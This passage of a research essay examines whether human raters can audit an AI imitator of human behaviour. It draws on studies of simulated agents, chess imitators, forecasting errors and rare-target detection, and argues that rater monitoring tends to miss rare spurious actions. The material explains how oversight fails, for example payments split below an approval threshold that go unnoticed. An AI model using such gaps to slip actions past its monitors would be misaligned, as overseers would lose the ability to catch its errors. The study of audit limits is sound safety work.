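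Judges felt about as sure of their answers with the new agent as with the symbolic agent, even though the typical judge got three out of six right with the new agent and five out of six with the symbolic one.

The judges also understood the question in different ways. One, thinking of real life, objected that a person who jumped from such a height would be badly hurt. Another, thinking of someone playing a game, took bumping into a wall as a human sign, because players get distracted and look away from the screen. In a sample of 53 explanations, 11 were clearly about game players, 2 were clearly about real life, and 40 could have been about either. An auditor who asks what a bookkeeper would plausibly do would have to tell raters whether to imagine an ideal bookkeeper or a tired one using clumsy software.

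### Ratings of behaviour that are really ratings of words

Some studies that seem to be about behaviour had people rate text. *Generative Agents* (Park and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. A language model controlled 25 characters in a simulated town, each with a stored memory of its experiences. After two simulated days, the researchers interviewed the characters, asking questions such as what they would do if their breakfast were burning. A hundred people then ranked five sets of answers by how believable they were. One set came from the full system, three from versions with some of the memory functions switched off, and one from online workers answering in character.

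The full system scored 29.89 and the workers 22.95 on a scale similar to chess ratings. Two of the reduced versions also beat the workers, with scores of 26.88 and 25.64, and the weakest version scored 21.21.

This comparison is weak evidence that simulated people behave more believably than real ones. It covered what characters said they would do, not what they did. The human answers came from one worker per character, who had watched a replay of that character's life and read its memories. These workers had to imitate a character that the machine had created, which gave the machine an advantage. The lead author checked the quality of only one answer from each worker, and had four workers' sets of answers replaced. Park and colleagues say they meant the workers as a basic standard, not as the best that people could do.

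More fundamentally, these characters have no real counterparts whose behaviour anyone could count, so there is no p to compare the ratings with. When the researchers inspected the simulation, they found that a few characters went into shops after closing time and some walked into a single-person bathroom while someone was using it. Neither action looks strange in itself, so a rater would need to know the opening hours, or that the bathroom was occupied, to notice the error. Ranking interview answers could not have revealed either problem.

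*UXSim* (2026) has a similar weakness. Ten graduate students rated logs of simulated search sessions. They gave a simulator based on a language model 4.4 out of 5 for plausibility and 4.1 for human-likeness, and gave one that followed fixed rules 2.1 and 1.9. But the language-model simulator's logs included its written "thoughts" and "reflections", so the students may have been responding partly to its prose. The comparison also had no human logs to show what score real behaviour would get.

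### Checking simulated shoppers against real ones

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, distinguish *believability*, or how human a simulation seems to people, from *accuracy*, or how closely it matches what people do. They tested accuracy on 31,865 Amazon shopping sessions. From the current page and all of the shopper's previous actions, a model had to predict the next action exactly, including the wording of a search or the product clicked. The best model that was only prompted predicted 11.86% of actions correctly. A small model trained on shoppers' records reached 17.26%.

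An action can be plausible without being what the person did. In one of their examples, a shopper searched for "disney gift" and then for "disney gift card". The trained model predicted the second search, whereas Claude clicked on a gift card in the results. Most raters would probably accept that click. The difference appears only in the totals, where the prompted models bought and used filters too often and rarely revised a search. Real shoppers searched 2.82 times per session on average, over seven times as often as they used a filter.

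Exact matching is a harsh test, however, because people in the same situation do different things. Suppose that 30% of bookkeepers ask for the timesheets, 30% pay for 30 hours and query the rest, 20% pass the matter to a manager, 15% leave it until Monday and 5% pay for all 40 hours. A perfect imitator chooses each action with the same probability as a bookkeeper, so it matches a given bookkeeper's choice with a probability equal to the sum of the squared probabilities:

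0.30² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.245.

A perfect copy would therefore score only 24.5%. A system that always asked for the timesheets would score 30%, despite being a worse imitation. Like a judge's overall accuracy, the score would barely change with a spurious mass of 1 in 10,000, which would lower the perfect copy's score to 24.498%.

Low scores like those in the Amazon study thus don't prove that a simulation is unlike people. Lu and colleagues recommend also comparing the overall mix of actions. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) later did so on a larger scale in *UserArena*, collecting 64,729 sessions from 11,010 users of a large Asian shopping platform. They tested nine simulated shoppers, all built on the same small language model, and had people judge four. For each of the four, three annotators compared 200 pairs of sessions, each pair with one real and one simulated session,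 and either picked the one they thought was simulated or said they were unsure.

The table compares the four simulators with the logs. OPTD is the researchers' own method. The first column is the share of next decisions that matched exactly, excluding scrolling and weighting each type of action equally. The second compares what simulated and real shoppers did after viewing a product, on a scale where 0 means identical proportions and 1 means no overlap.

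| Simulator | Next decision matched | Difference in decisions after viewing a product | Error in average session length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPTD | 32.0% | 0.016 | 1.7 actions |
| Customer-R1 | 31.1% | 0.195 | 2.9 actions |
| STA | 29.0% | 0.025 | 1.8 actions |
| A/B Agent | 1.6% | 0.670 | 9.7 actions |

Annotators correctly identified OPTD's sessions least often, and most often mistook the real session for the machine's when OPTD was the alternative. So the most believable simulator was also the closest match to real behaviour. This is evidence for the third premise that comes from actions rather than prose. Customer-R1 matched nearly as many single decisions but was easier to spot, perhaps because its sessions as a whole were less like real ones. An auditor who shows raters isolated actions would lose the evidence that whole sessions provide.

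Yet even OPTD's behaviour differed from that of real shoppers in a way that mattered commercially. The platform had tested two ways of ranking products on real users and measured the difference in how often they clicked. OPTD reproduced 71% of that difference. Two general-purpose models, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, overestimated it, producing 158% and 215% of the real difference, so newer and larger models do not automatically predict human reactions accurately.

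### Sounding human while behaving differently

Believability and accuracy can differ more when the simulated person mostly talks. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), 20 participants read conversations between an AI assistant and a retail customer, who was either a person or a simulation. They judged the improved simulator to be human 80.4% of the time, real people 80.0% and an older simulator 46.5%. The researchers also scored each customer on 19 measures of behaviour, and a classifier based on these scores correlated at 0.49 with the participants' judgements. The classifier's results and the judgements evidently overlap, but each leaves much of the variation in the other unexplained.

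Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, deliberately introduced ten faults into simulated users to test whether standard measures would detect them. These users direct an AI agent that builds things such as web apps or games. The faults included changing the user's goal, dropping a requirement and telling the user to approve broken work. Sets of measures from three earlier projects detected six, five and six of the ten faults. Their combined scores were even better for the users who approved broken work than for the unaltered ones.

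A simulated user who thanks the agent and accepts a broken page may sound natural, so a rater has to open the page to see that the approval is wrong. Real users often object. *PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 16,000 sessions and found that users explicitly corrected the assistant in 38.7% of those with more than one user message.

Zhou and colleagues designed new measures that detected all ten faults. They also found that a simulated population can resemble real users overall while individual members pursue the wrong goal or ignore a requirement. The measures were automated, so the experiment does not show that human raters would miss the same faults. Each faulty user also had altered instructions for a whole session, so a fault that appeared once in 10,000 sessions would be much harder to detect.

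### Rare moves in chess

Rare actions are easier to study in chess because its records are enormous and its rules are exact. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained an imitator called Allie on 91 million online games. Its most probable move matched the human player's 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for an earlier imitator, Maia. After their games, 28.9% of Allie's opponents strongly agreed that it was humanlike, as did 24.8% of Maia's. Both groups knew they were playing a machine, which probably affected their answers.

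Players repeatedly complained about Allie's blunders late in the game, although its predictions of human moves became more accurate as games went on. One player wrote that a lost piece "seemed to come out of nowhere" and could find no continuation in which giving it up made sense. Zhang and colleagues suggest that knowing about the machine may have influenced such comments. But the complaints and the accuracy figure can both be true, because the figure concerns only Allie's most probable move. Some versions of Allie chose moves at random according to their probabilities, so they could occasionally play an improbable move that no person would make, even as Allie's predictions improved.

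Later chess research still uses move matching, which *Chessformer* (2026), the paper presenting a newer version of Maia, calls the standard test of human emulation. The paper's test set excludes the rest of a game once a player has less than 30 seconds left, because hurried moves are noisier. This is reasonable for comparing models, but it removes many of the positions in which people make strange moves, and an auditor needs to know what those moves are. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) objects that move matching penalises natural variation. Adding search to its models of 16 world champions made them match fewer individual moves, but brought their overall distribution of moves closer to the champions'.

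Zhang and colleagues examined some rare human moves separately. Allie predicted 70.4% of *en passant* captures, an unusual way of taking a pawn, and 92.0% of the moves that completed a threefold repetition, which lets a player claim a draw. Judging by the margin of error, there were only about 130 of these repetitions among 884,049 test positions. But a move that is rare overall can still be the obvious choice when it is available. These results show that Allie reproduces some unusual human moves, but not whether it avoids moves that people don't make.

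Shopping data have the same limitation. In *UserArena*, purchases made up only 1.02% of recorded actions. The logs can show whether a simulator buys too rarely or too often, but they contain no examples of actions that shoppers never take.

The closest any of these studies came to measuring spurious mass was the probability Allie gave to illegal chess moves, which could be measured without human judges. An illegal move has a p of zero because the website won't accept it, and the rules identify every one. In positions from real games, Allie's most probable move was always legal, but it gave illegal moves a total probability of 0.2%. Zhang and colleagues call this vanishingly small, but it is 20 times the spurious mass of the bookkeeping imitator. Without a filter, 40 moves drawn from Allie's distribution would have about an 8% chance of including at least one illegal move.

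The share was also 0.2% in games of random legal moves, which look nothing like human play. But it rose to 4.1% in random positions where the king was in check and most moves were therefore illegal. So the imitator made errors about 20 times as often when an unfamiliar position coincided with a strict rule. None of the studies of human-likeness showed judges such moves and asked whether a person would make them. A chess program can delete illegal moves, but no rule identifies the legal moves that a person would never play. The 0.2% does not include those legal moves.

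## How well people predict what other people do

A rater has to know how people play chess to pick out the legal moves that nobody would make. The audit's fourth premise is that raters have this kind of knowledge about human behavior, even in unusual situations. A rater without it might raise a false alarm by rejecting something people do, which makes the imitator look worse than it is, or might accept something people never do, which makes the imitator look safer than it is. Psychologists have found both kinds of error.

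### Milgram's obedience experiment

The best-known false alarm concerns an experiment at Yale University in the early 1960s. For *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men from the New Haven area for what they believed was a study of memory. Each man acted as a teacher who had to give a learner an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock". The learner was an accomplice who received no shocks. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and after 315 volts he fell silent. If the teacher wanted to stop, the experimenter told him to continue, using up to four set phrases, the last of which was "You have no other choice, you must go on."

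Milgram described his obedience experiment in detail to 14 psychology students and asked them how 100 Americans of various ages and occupations would behave. On average, the students predicted that 1.2% would give the highest shock, and no student predicted more than 3%. Milgram also asked 40 psychiatrists, who predicted about 0.1% (Blass, 1999, *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years*). In the experiment, 26 of the 40 men who took part (65%) gave the highest shock, and nobody stopped before 300 volts.

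The study had only 40 participants, so the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 50% to 78%, but the predictions were far below that range. An auditor who took the students' 1.2% as p would have concluded that a perfectly accurate imitator gave the highest shock 54 times as often as people do.

Later predictions were less extreme. Blass describes a 1971 study in which Don Mixon read people the method section of Milgram's paper and asked what 100 American men would do. On average, women predicted that 34% would obey fully, and men predicted 44%. Nobody predicted full obedience when Mixon changed the description to make it clear that the learner was in danger, but 90% did when he played down the signs of harm.

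Mixon argued that Milgram's predictors and participants were responding to different situations. The participants were in a university laboratory, and the experimenter assured them that the shocks caused no permanent tissue damage, so they may have trusted that nobody would come to harm. A predictor who reads about dangerous shocks imagines a crueller act. In another study that Blass reviews, people who were told that the shocks were "potentially dangerous" predicted an obedience rate of only about 11%. The psychologist Lee Ross argued instead that predictors pay too much attention to people's characters and too little to the pressure of the situation.

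Milgram's data count partly against Mixon. Participants rated the pain of the last shocks they gave at an average of 13.4 out of 14, and many of them sweated, trembled or stuttered. They plainly didn't think the shocks were harmless, although they could have believed they were agonising but not dangerous. V. Lee Hamilton replied to Mixon that the participants gave the shocks regardless of what they believed. She compared them to employees who make an unsafe product while trusting that their company would not endanger its customers.

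Hamilton's reply is more relevant to an audit, because p measures what people do, not what they think they are doing. But Mixon's results are a reason to take care over the descriptions that raters see. If the bookkeeping imitator proposes to pay for all 40 hours after the finance director has telephoned twice to insist on it, a rater whose summary leaves out the calls may find the payment hard to believe.

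Some critics also argue that participants obeyed the experimenter as a scientific expert, so the result is weak evidence about obedience to officials or officers, whose power comes from their position. Milgram eventually accepted that the experimenter had both kinds of authority. When Blass showed students part of a film of the experiment and asked them to rank six explanations for a participant's obedience, they ranked expertise and the right to give orders almost equally. This dispute affects which other situations the result applies to, but it doesn't change the fact that the predictors were wrong about the situation Milgram had described to them.

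In other researchers' versions of the experiment, between 28% and 91% of participants obeyed fully, with no trend over the 22 years that Blass covers. Even the lowest rate is 23 times the students' prediction. Because the rates vary so much, a rater who had memorised Milgram's 65% could be badly wrong about a slightly different set-up. Knowing about the experiment also doesn't seem to help people recognise a similar situation. In an unpublished 1982 study, participants read a detailed account of Milgram's experiment and then took the experimenter's role, giving orders to a "teacher" who was secretly an actor. The actor became distressed and begged to stop, but 22 of the 24 participants kept ordering higher shocks up to the maximum.

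Milgram's predictors thought that a common act was rare. Their mistake shows how much people can underestimate the force of a situation, but it does not measure how well they can tell an act that one person in a million would commit from an act that nobody would. Raters who made only this kind of mistake would flag too many actions, which would be inconvenient but fairly safe. However, people tend to judge events that really are rare as more likely than they are.

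### Why rare events seem more common than they are

Raters can overestimate rare events even if they have no bias towards high answers. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) explain in *Unrealistic comparative optimism* that random errors pull average estimates of probability towards the middle of the scale. Because a probability cannot be below zero, estimates for a rare event have far more room to be too high than too low.

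Suppose 100 raters estimate how often bookkeepers take an action whose true probability is 1 in 10,000. Ninety-five of them give the exact answer, and the other five misread the question and pick a number at random between 0% and 100%. Those five answers average about 50%, so the average for the whole group is about 2.5%, or 250 times too high. If bookkeepers never took the action, and the same 95 raters knew that, the group's average would still be about 2.5%, lower by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

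The median would be right in both cases, because most of the raters were right. Averages can also mislead when every rater makes an honest attempt. If the true value is 1 in 10,000, and half the raters guess ten times too high (1 in 1,000) and half guess ten times too low (1 in 100,000), the ordinary average is about 1 in 2,000, which is five times too high. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the answers, is exactly 1 in 10,000.

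But a better average does not solve the whole problem. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), people estimated how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. Causes of death are only a rough substitute for human actions, but the estimates can be checked against official counts. As a reference point, the researchers told one group that motor vehicle accidents caused 50,000 deaths a year, and told another group that electrocution caused 1,000. The table shows the geometric means of the estimates for some of the causes.

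| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Estimate, with motor accidents as reference | Estimate, with electrocution as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 0 | 88 | 37 |
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

The respondents knew roughly which causes of death were more common. On logarithmic scales, their estimates correlated at about 0.9 with the true numbers in both groups. But the respondents greatly compressed the range, as raters had done with the slider for improbable and impossible events. Excluding smallpox, the true numbers ranged from 1 to 1.7 million, while the first group's estimates ranged from 38 to about 87,000.

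Smallpox is the closest case to a spurious action, because nobody died of it. The estimates of 88 and 37 may overstate the error. They are geometric means, which would be zero if anyone had answered zero, so either nobody did or the researchers adjusted or left out those answers. Still, most respondents evidently thought smallpox killed at least some people.

The reference point also affected the estimates. The group given the larger number gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, and its estimate for botulism was more than four times as high. An auditor who tells raters how often bookkeepers ask for timesheets, to help them, might therefore raise their estimates for everything else, including the 2126 due date. Lichtenstein and colleagues told people where bias was likely to come from and asked them to avoid it, but this did not help.

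Their paper is better known for its claim that people overestimate dramatic causes of death, such as tornadoes and homicide, because newspapers report them so often. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, compared the original data with later studies in Germany and Switzerland. The media gave too much attention to dramatic deaths in all three datasets, but only Lichtenstein's respondents reliably overestimated them. Pachur compared how people ranked the causes, so this result does not challenge the finding that people's estimates span too narrow a range.

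Pachur's further analyses suggest that people judge such frequencies more from cases in their own social circle than from the media. This is sensible for common events but helps little with very rare ones. A bookkeeper who has seen 2,000 disputed invoices has an 82% chance of never having seen an action with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Even a careful search of memory would usually fail to distinguish that action from one that no bookkeeper takes.

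### Treating one's own choice as typical

When raters can't remember a case, they may ask themselves what they would do. In *The "False Consensus Effect"*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) found that people tend to see their own choices as relatively common and other choices as odd. In the most realistic of their four studies, they asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that said either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Forty-eight agreed. Those who agreed estimated on average that 62% of students would agree, while those who refused estimated 33%. The gap was wider for "Repent", where half the students agreed and the estimates were 64% and 23%.

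Some gap is reasonable, because a person's own choice is evidence about what others would do. Suppose someone thinks beforehand that every rate of agreement from 0% to 100% is equally likely. By Bayes' rule, this person should estimate 67% after agreeing and 33% after refusing, which is very close to what the students said. So the students may have been rational, but if they reasoned this way, they knew almost nothing about other students beyond their own answer.

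The effect can cause either of the audit's errors. A scrupulous rater who would never pay for all 40 hours may wrongly reject that action, while one who enjoys finding loopholes in software may wrongly accept the 2126 due date. Ross and colleagues note that the effect is only relative. People who walk tightropes between skyscrapers know that few others do, but they probably find it less strange than other people do.

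In a later experiment, people estimated a rate that was measured exactly, and were paid for correct guesses. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013), 105 students chatted for ten minutes in groups of three strangers. Each student then unexpectedly played a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. A player could keep $3 or transfer it, which gave the other player $6. Both players earned more if both transferred the money than if both kept it, but each player earned more by keeping it, whatever the other did. Players cooperated, by transferring the money, in 66% of their decisions.

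Other students watched videos of the conversations and guessed who had cooperated with whom. They underestimated cooperation, predicting it only about 51–55% of the time, a range implied by the paper's figures for chance accuracy. The players themselves were closer to the true rate overall, but they could not tell who would cooperate. When they guessed how a partner had treated them, they were right in 109 of 206 cases (53%). Always guessing "cooperate" would have been right 66% of the time.

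The players guessed in 87% of cases that their partner had made the same choice as they had. They made their own choices first, so those who had kept the money may have predicted selfishness partly to feel better about it. Manson and colleagues cannot separate this motive from a sincere belief that others think alike. An audit avoids the problem if its raters have no decision of their own to justify, but bookkeepers who rate proposals may have cut corners at work and want to justify that.

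### When forecasts of behaviour are accurate

People can predict behaviour well under some conditions. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academic experts and non-experts to forecast how much work people would do under 15 different treatments. Some treatments changed people's pay, and others used psychological motivation. The experts' average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of individual forecasts. More senior or more widely cited academics were no more accurate than others. As a group, the experts did better than the non-experts, but were no better at ranking the treatments from least to most effective.

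*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) supports the value of averaging with a much larger collection of 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast was a good guide to which treatments had larger effects, although forecasters generally overestimated the effects. Expertise in the relevant field did not improve accuracy, but a panel of motivated people who forecast repeatedly did better than others. An auditor might therefore get better judgments from a small, committed group of raters than from experts.

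Confident forecasters were less accurate in this collection, but in DellaVigna and Pope's experiment confidence was one of the measures that helped identify good forecasters. It would therefore be risky to give confident raters more weight without first checking their accuracy.

These results conflict with Milgram's less than they seem to. Forecasters who predict how a change in pay affects average effort are predicting a small change in something that most participants do. They did not have to estimate the probability of a bizarre action that only one participant in 10,000 would take, so their success provides little evidence about the smallest values of p.

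### What averaging can and cannot remove

A simple model shows how much averaging helps when raters share a mistake, as the readers of dating profiles did. Suppose raters estimate the logarithm of p. Each estimate is off by an amount b that all the raters share, plus an individual error that is independent of the others and has a standard deviation of σ. The expected squared error of the average of n raters is then

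b² + σ²/n.

The second term shrinks as the auditor adds raters, but b² stays the same. Suppose the shared error makes everyone's estimate ten times too high, and individual errors are also typically a factor of ten (b = σ = 1 in base-10 logarithms). The typical error, which is the square root of this formula, is then a factor of 26 for a single rater, 10.5 for the average of 25 raters, and 10 for the average of 1,000.

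Almost all of the error in the predictions of Milgram's students was shared. All 14 students gave estimates between 0% and 3%, when the actual figure was 65%. Random error can't explain this, because it would have pulled their estimates towards 50%. Averaging the estimates did not reduce the error, and the predictions of 40 psychiatrists were even worse. Someone who saw only how closely the students agreed would have had good reason to trust them.

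Averaging did cancel some of the error in the sandwich-board study. The average estimate of all 80 students was about 50%, which was closer to the true rate of 60% than the refusers' 33%, because the group included people who had made each choice. If an auditor had hired only people who would have refused, they would have tended to err in the same direction. A panel of careful, well-rested auditors could likewise all make the same mistake about what bookkeepers do at the end of a long day.

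How much averaging helps depends on whether raters make the same mistakes, as well as on how accurate each rater is. In *Policy choice and the wisdom of crowds*, Otis collected forecasts from 863 academic experts about seven large experiments, and only 65% of individual experts could tell which of two policies would work better. If each expert had a 65% chance of being right and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote of 31 experts would be right about 96% of the time. But if they were all wrong on the same 35% of comparisons, the majority would be right only 65% of the time, however many experts voted.

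Averaging people's guesses also cannot add knowledge that none of them has. Six people guessed each decision in Manson and colleagues' experiment, and they agreed with one another no more often than expected by chance. Their guesses therefore shared almost no information about individual players that a majority vote could use.

More information may not remove a shared error. *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* reports that forecasters overestimated the effect of the programme being tested and barely changed their forecasts when they learned that a pilot had found no effect. Those who called themselves experts in the area were especially resistant to changing theirs.

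An auditor can correct for a consistent shared error by comparing earlier forecasts with known results. DellaVigna and Vivalt show how to improve forecasts by shrinking predicted effects and giving more weight to accurate forecasts. For example, if past forecasts were typically twice the true effect, the auditor would halve the next one. A firm could make a similar correction for common bookkeeping actions, because its records show how often they occur. But Lichtenstein's respondents overestimated deaths from botulism by a factor of at least 44 and underestimated deaths from heart disease by a factor of at least 28, so a correction that works for common events can make estimates of rare ones worse. To correct estimates for an action with a probability of 1 in a million, the firm would need comparable actions whose true rates it already knew, and its records are too small to provide them.

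## Searching for rare errors: attention, false alarms and sample size

A rater who knows that no bookkeeper would change a due date to 2126 still has to notice when the imitator proposes it. The audit's fifth premise is that raters see enough spurious actions and stay alert to them. At 30 seconds per proposal, a rater could read about 1,000 in a long working day and would see a spurious one about once every two weeks. Psychologists have studied searches for such rare targets mostly by having people look for objects in pictures.

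### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search displays somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. The observers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1 display in 100 did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

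According to the leading explanation, people miss rare targets for two reasons. When targets are rare, people need stronger evidence before they decide that something is a target. They also give up sooner and answer that nothing is there, perhaps without having looked at the target. Eye-tracking studies support both reasons. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that radiologists never looked at the area around more than a third of the cancers they missed. According to CREST's *detecting rare targets*, a guide for security staff, people also often look at a rare target and fail to identify it.

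*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared people's performance when targets appeared about 50% of the time with their performance when targets appeared between 1% and 30% of the time. At low prevalence, people's criterion for reporting a target was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. Still, the result suggests that when targets are rare, people become less willing to report them but remain able to recognise them.

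Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, mixed 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, which raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six, and seven were found by all six.

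The laboratory differed from the clinic in more than prevalence, though Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated when they believed the patients were real. False alarms fell from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic, as they would under a stricter criterion, but the difference was not statistically significant. The hit and false-alarm rates imply a d′ of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic. The radiologists may therefore also have been worse at telling which cases had cancer in the clinic, although 50 cancers are too few to be sure.

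A cancer rate of 1% is still 100 times the spurious share in the bookkeeping example. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied much rarer targets using data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for banned items in simulated X-rays of luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). Each tenfold drop in an item's frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

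The players were not professionals, and some rare items may have been hard to recognise for reasons other than rarity. But the frequency of each kind of item mattered, as well as the overall share of bags that contained a banned item. This makes an audit harder, because the imitator's spurious mass of 1 in 10,000 may be spread over a hundred different oddities, each with a probability of about 1 in a million.

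### Misses that people can correct

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many of these misses happened because people pressed the wrong key. They had 20 young adults look for a tool among up to 18 photographed objects. Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Displays containing a tool | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed before corrections | Missed after corrections |
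|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

The participants who could correct themselves went back and reported most of the rarest tools they had at first missed. They had evidently noticed these tools only after starting to answer "no". Fleck and Mitroff conclude that prevalence does not affect errors when people can correct them. That is too strong, because misses still rose from 4% to 10%. The group also had only ten people, who each saw just 20 of the rarest tools, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real effect.

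They also doubted that the effect would matter much in radiology, because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while participants in their study took less than three seconds per display. Evans and colleagues' results count against this, because radiologists reading at their normal pace are unlikely to have missed 30% of cancers through hasty key presses. An audit form should let raters change an answer, but we shouldn't expect this to remove most of the misses.

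### When rarity makes people flag more

Rarity can also have the opposite effect, making judges stricter. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked 84 students to act as members of an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short research proposals. For half of the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4% during the session. These students began to reject ambiguous proposals of a kind they had approved earlier, such as one to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. The other students, for whom the share stayed at a third, did not change their standard.

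Levari and colleagues call this *prevalence-induced concept change*. People widen a category as examples of it become rare. In other experiments, participants began to call purple dots blue when blue dots became rare. They did so even when the researchers had warned them that blue dots would become less common, or had told them to be consistent and offered a bonus for it.

The ethics experiment is more like an audit than searches for tools or tumours are, because participants read descriptions of proposed actions and made judgments that could not be checked against an answer key. A rater in the same position might approve a bookkeeper's phone call to the supplier's site manager early in the week, then reject the same call on Friday because they had seen nothing stranger in between.

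The effect may be fragile. In a March 2026 comment on FORRT's page *Prevalence-induced concept change*, which seeks replications of the work, a researcher reports that a student failed to replicate the first dot experiment with online participants. However, *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) did find the effect online, and also found that feedback could reverse it. The researchers reduced the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, participants called more of the ambiguous dots blue. When told after every dot whether they had been right, participants called fewer dots blue, as the low-prevalence effect predicts. Sensitivity hardly changed in either case.

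Lyu and colleagues suggest that participants were trying to correct themselves in both conditions. Someone who gets no feedback may notice that they keep answering "no", suspect they are being too strict, and relax. Someone who gets feedback learns that more and more of their mistakes are false alarms, and becomes more cautious about answering "yes".

Feedback also matters in visual search. In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, feedback after every trial was associated with an additional criterion shift of about one standard deviation. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), people looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 80% or 20% of displays. With feedback, participants missed more targets at the lower prevalence. Without it, their miss rate did not reliably change, but they raised more false alarms.

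Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback, and their participants still missed more of the rare tools, so feedback cannot be the whole explanation. But a message on the screen had told those participants how common tools would be. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, review the evidence and find that people become stricter about what counts as a target when they receive feedback or know that targets are rare. People tend to widen the category when they have neither and the category has no clear boundary, but this effect is weaker and less consistent.

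One experiment tested whether people could recognise blast cells, which are often a sign of leukaemia. When the share of these cells fell from 50% to 20%, novices and experts who received feedback became stricter about what they called a blast cell, while those without feedback changed little or not at all. Novices who began with feedback remained strict after it stopped, even when half of the cells were blast cells again.

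Some features of an audit could lead raters to flag more actions, and others could lead them to flag fewer. Nobody can tell raters whether their verdicts on real proposals are correct, and "plausibly" is a vague standard, so they might flag more and more. But an auditor who tells them to expect about one spurious action in 10,000 gives them a reason to flag fewer. So does a supervisor who dismisses nearly every flag, because raters will soon learn that their flags are usually wrong. The experiments on concept change also began with a period in which targets were common, whereas raters who have seen almost no spurious actions from the start have no earlier standard to relax.

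The low-prevalence effect is more dangerous for an audit than a wider category because it makes judges miss spurious actions, while a wider category mainly creates extra work.

### From pictures to proposals

The criterion shift probably also affects judgements of actions, because it occurs even when people don't have to search a cluttered picture, such as when they judge one cell at a time or decide whether two photographs show the same face. People handling simulated office email are also more likely to fall for an attack when attacks make up 1% of messages than when they make up 5% or 20%.

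Whether raters stop searching early depends more on the form of the proposal. A rater who sees one changed due date has almost nothing to search. A rater who sees 40 changed ledger entries has to search through them, as a screener searches a suitcase, and may approve the proposal after reading the first ten. Raters may also stop thinking too soon. A rater wondering why anyone would split a payment into 30 parts could give up before realizing that each part might fall below the approval threshold. None of these experiments measured whether people stop thinking too soon.

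The size of the effect is also uncertain. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2–5% of trials, at least 200 times the rate among the bookkeeping imitator's raw proposals. The 30% miss rate from the laboratory and the clinic is therefore not a sound estimate for an audit, where the game data suggest the rate could be much higher.

### Flags in a random sample

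Suppose the auditor draws a million proposals at random, of which 100 are spurious, and the raters have a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 5%. They flag 70 of the spurious proposals and 49,995 of the other 999,900. Only 70 of the 50,065 flags are correct, or 0.14%. Someone would have to check about 715 flags for each spurious proposal found, and the raters would still have missed 30.

These raters are fairly good, with a d′ of about 2.2. For half of their flags to be correct at the same hit rate, they could wrongly flag at most about 70 ordinary proposals in a million, which would require a d′ of about 4.3. Even the frequent users of language models who recognised machine-written articles so well had a d′ of about 3.3.

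The auditor can learn very little from the number of flags alone. The raters would flag 5% of the imitator's proposals if none were spurious, and 5.0065% if 1 in 10,000 were. Even if the auditor knew the false alarm rate exactly, they would need about 45 million proposals for that difference to equal two standard errors. The auditor therefore needs a second check to separate the spurious actions from the false alarms.

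### What a clean audit shows

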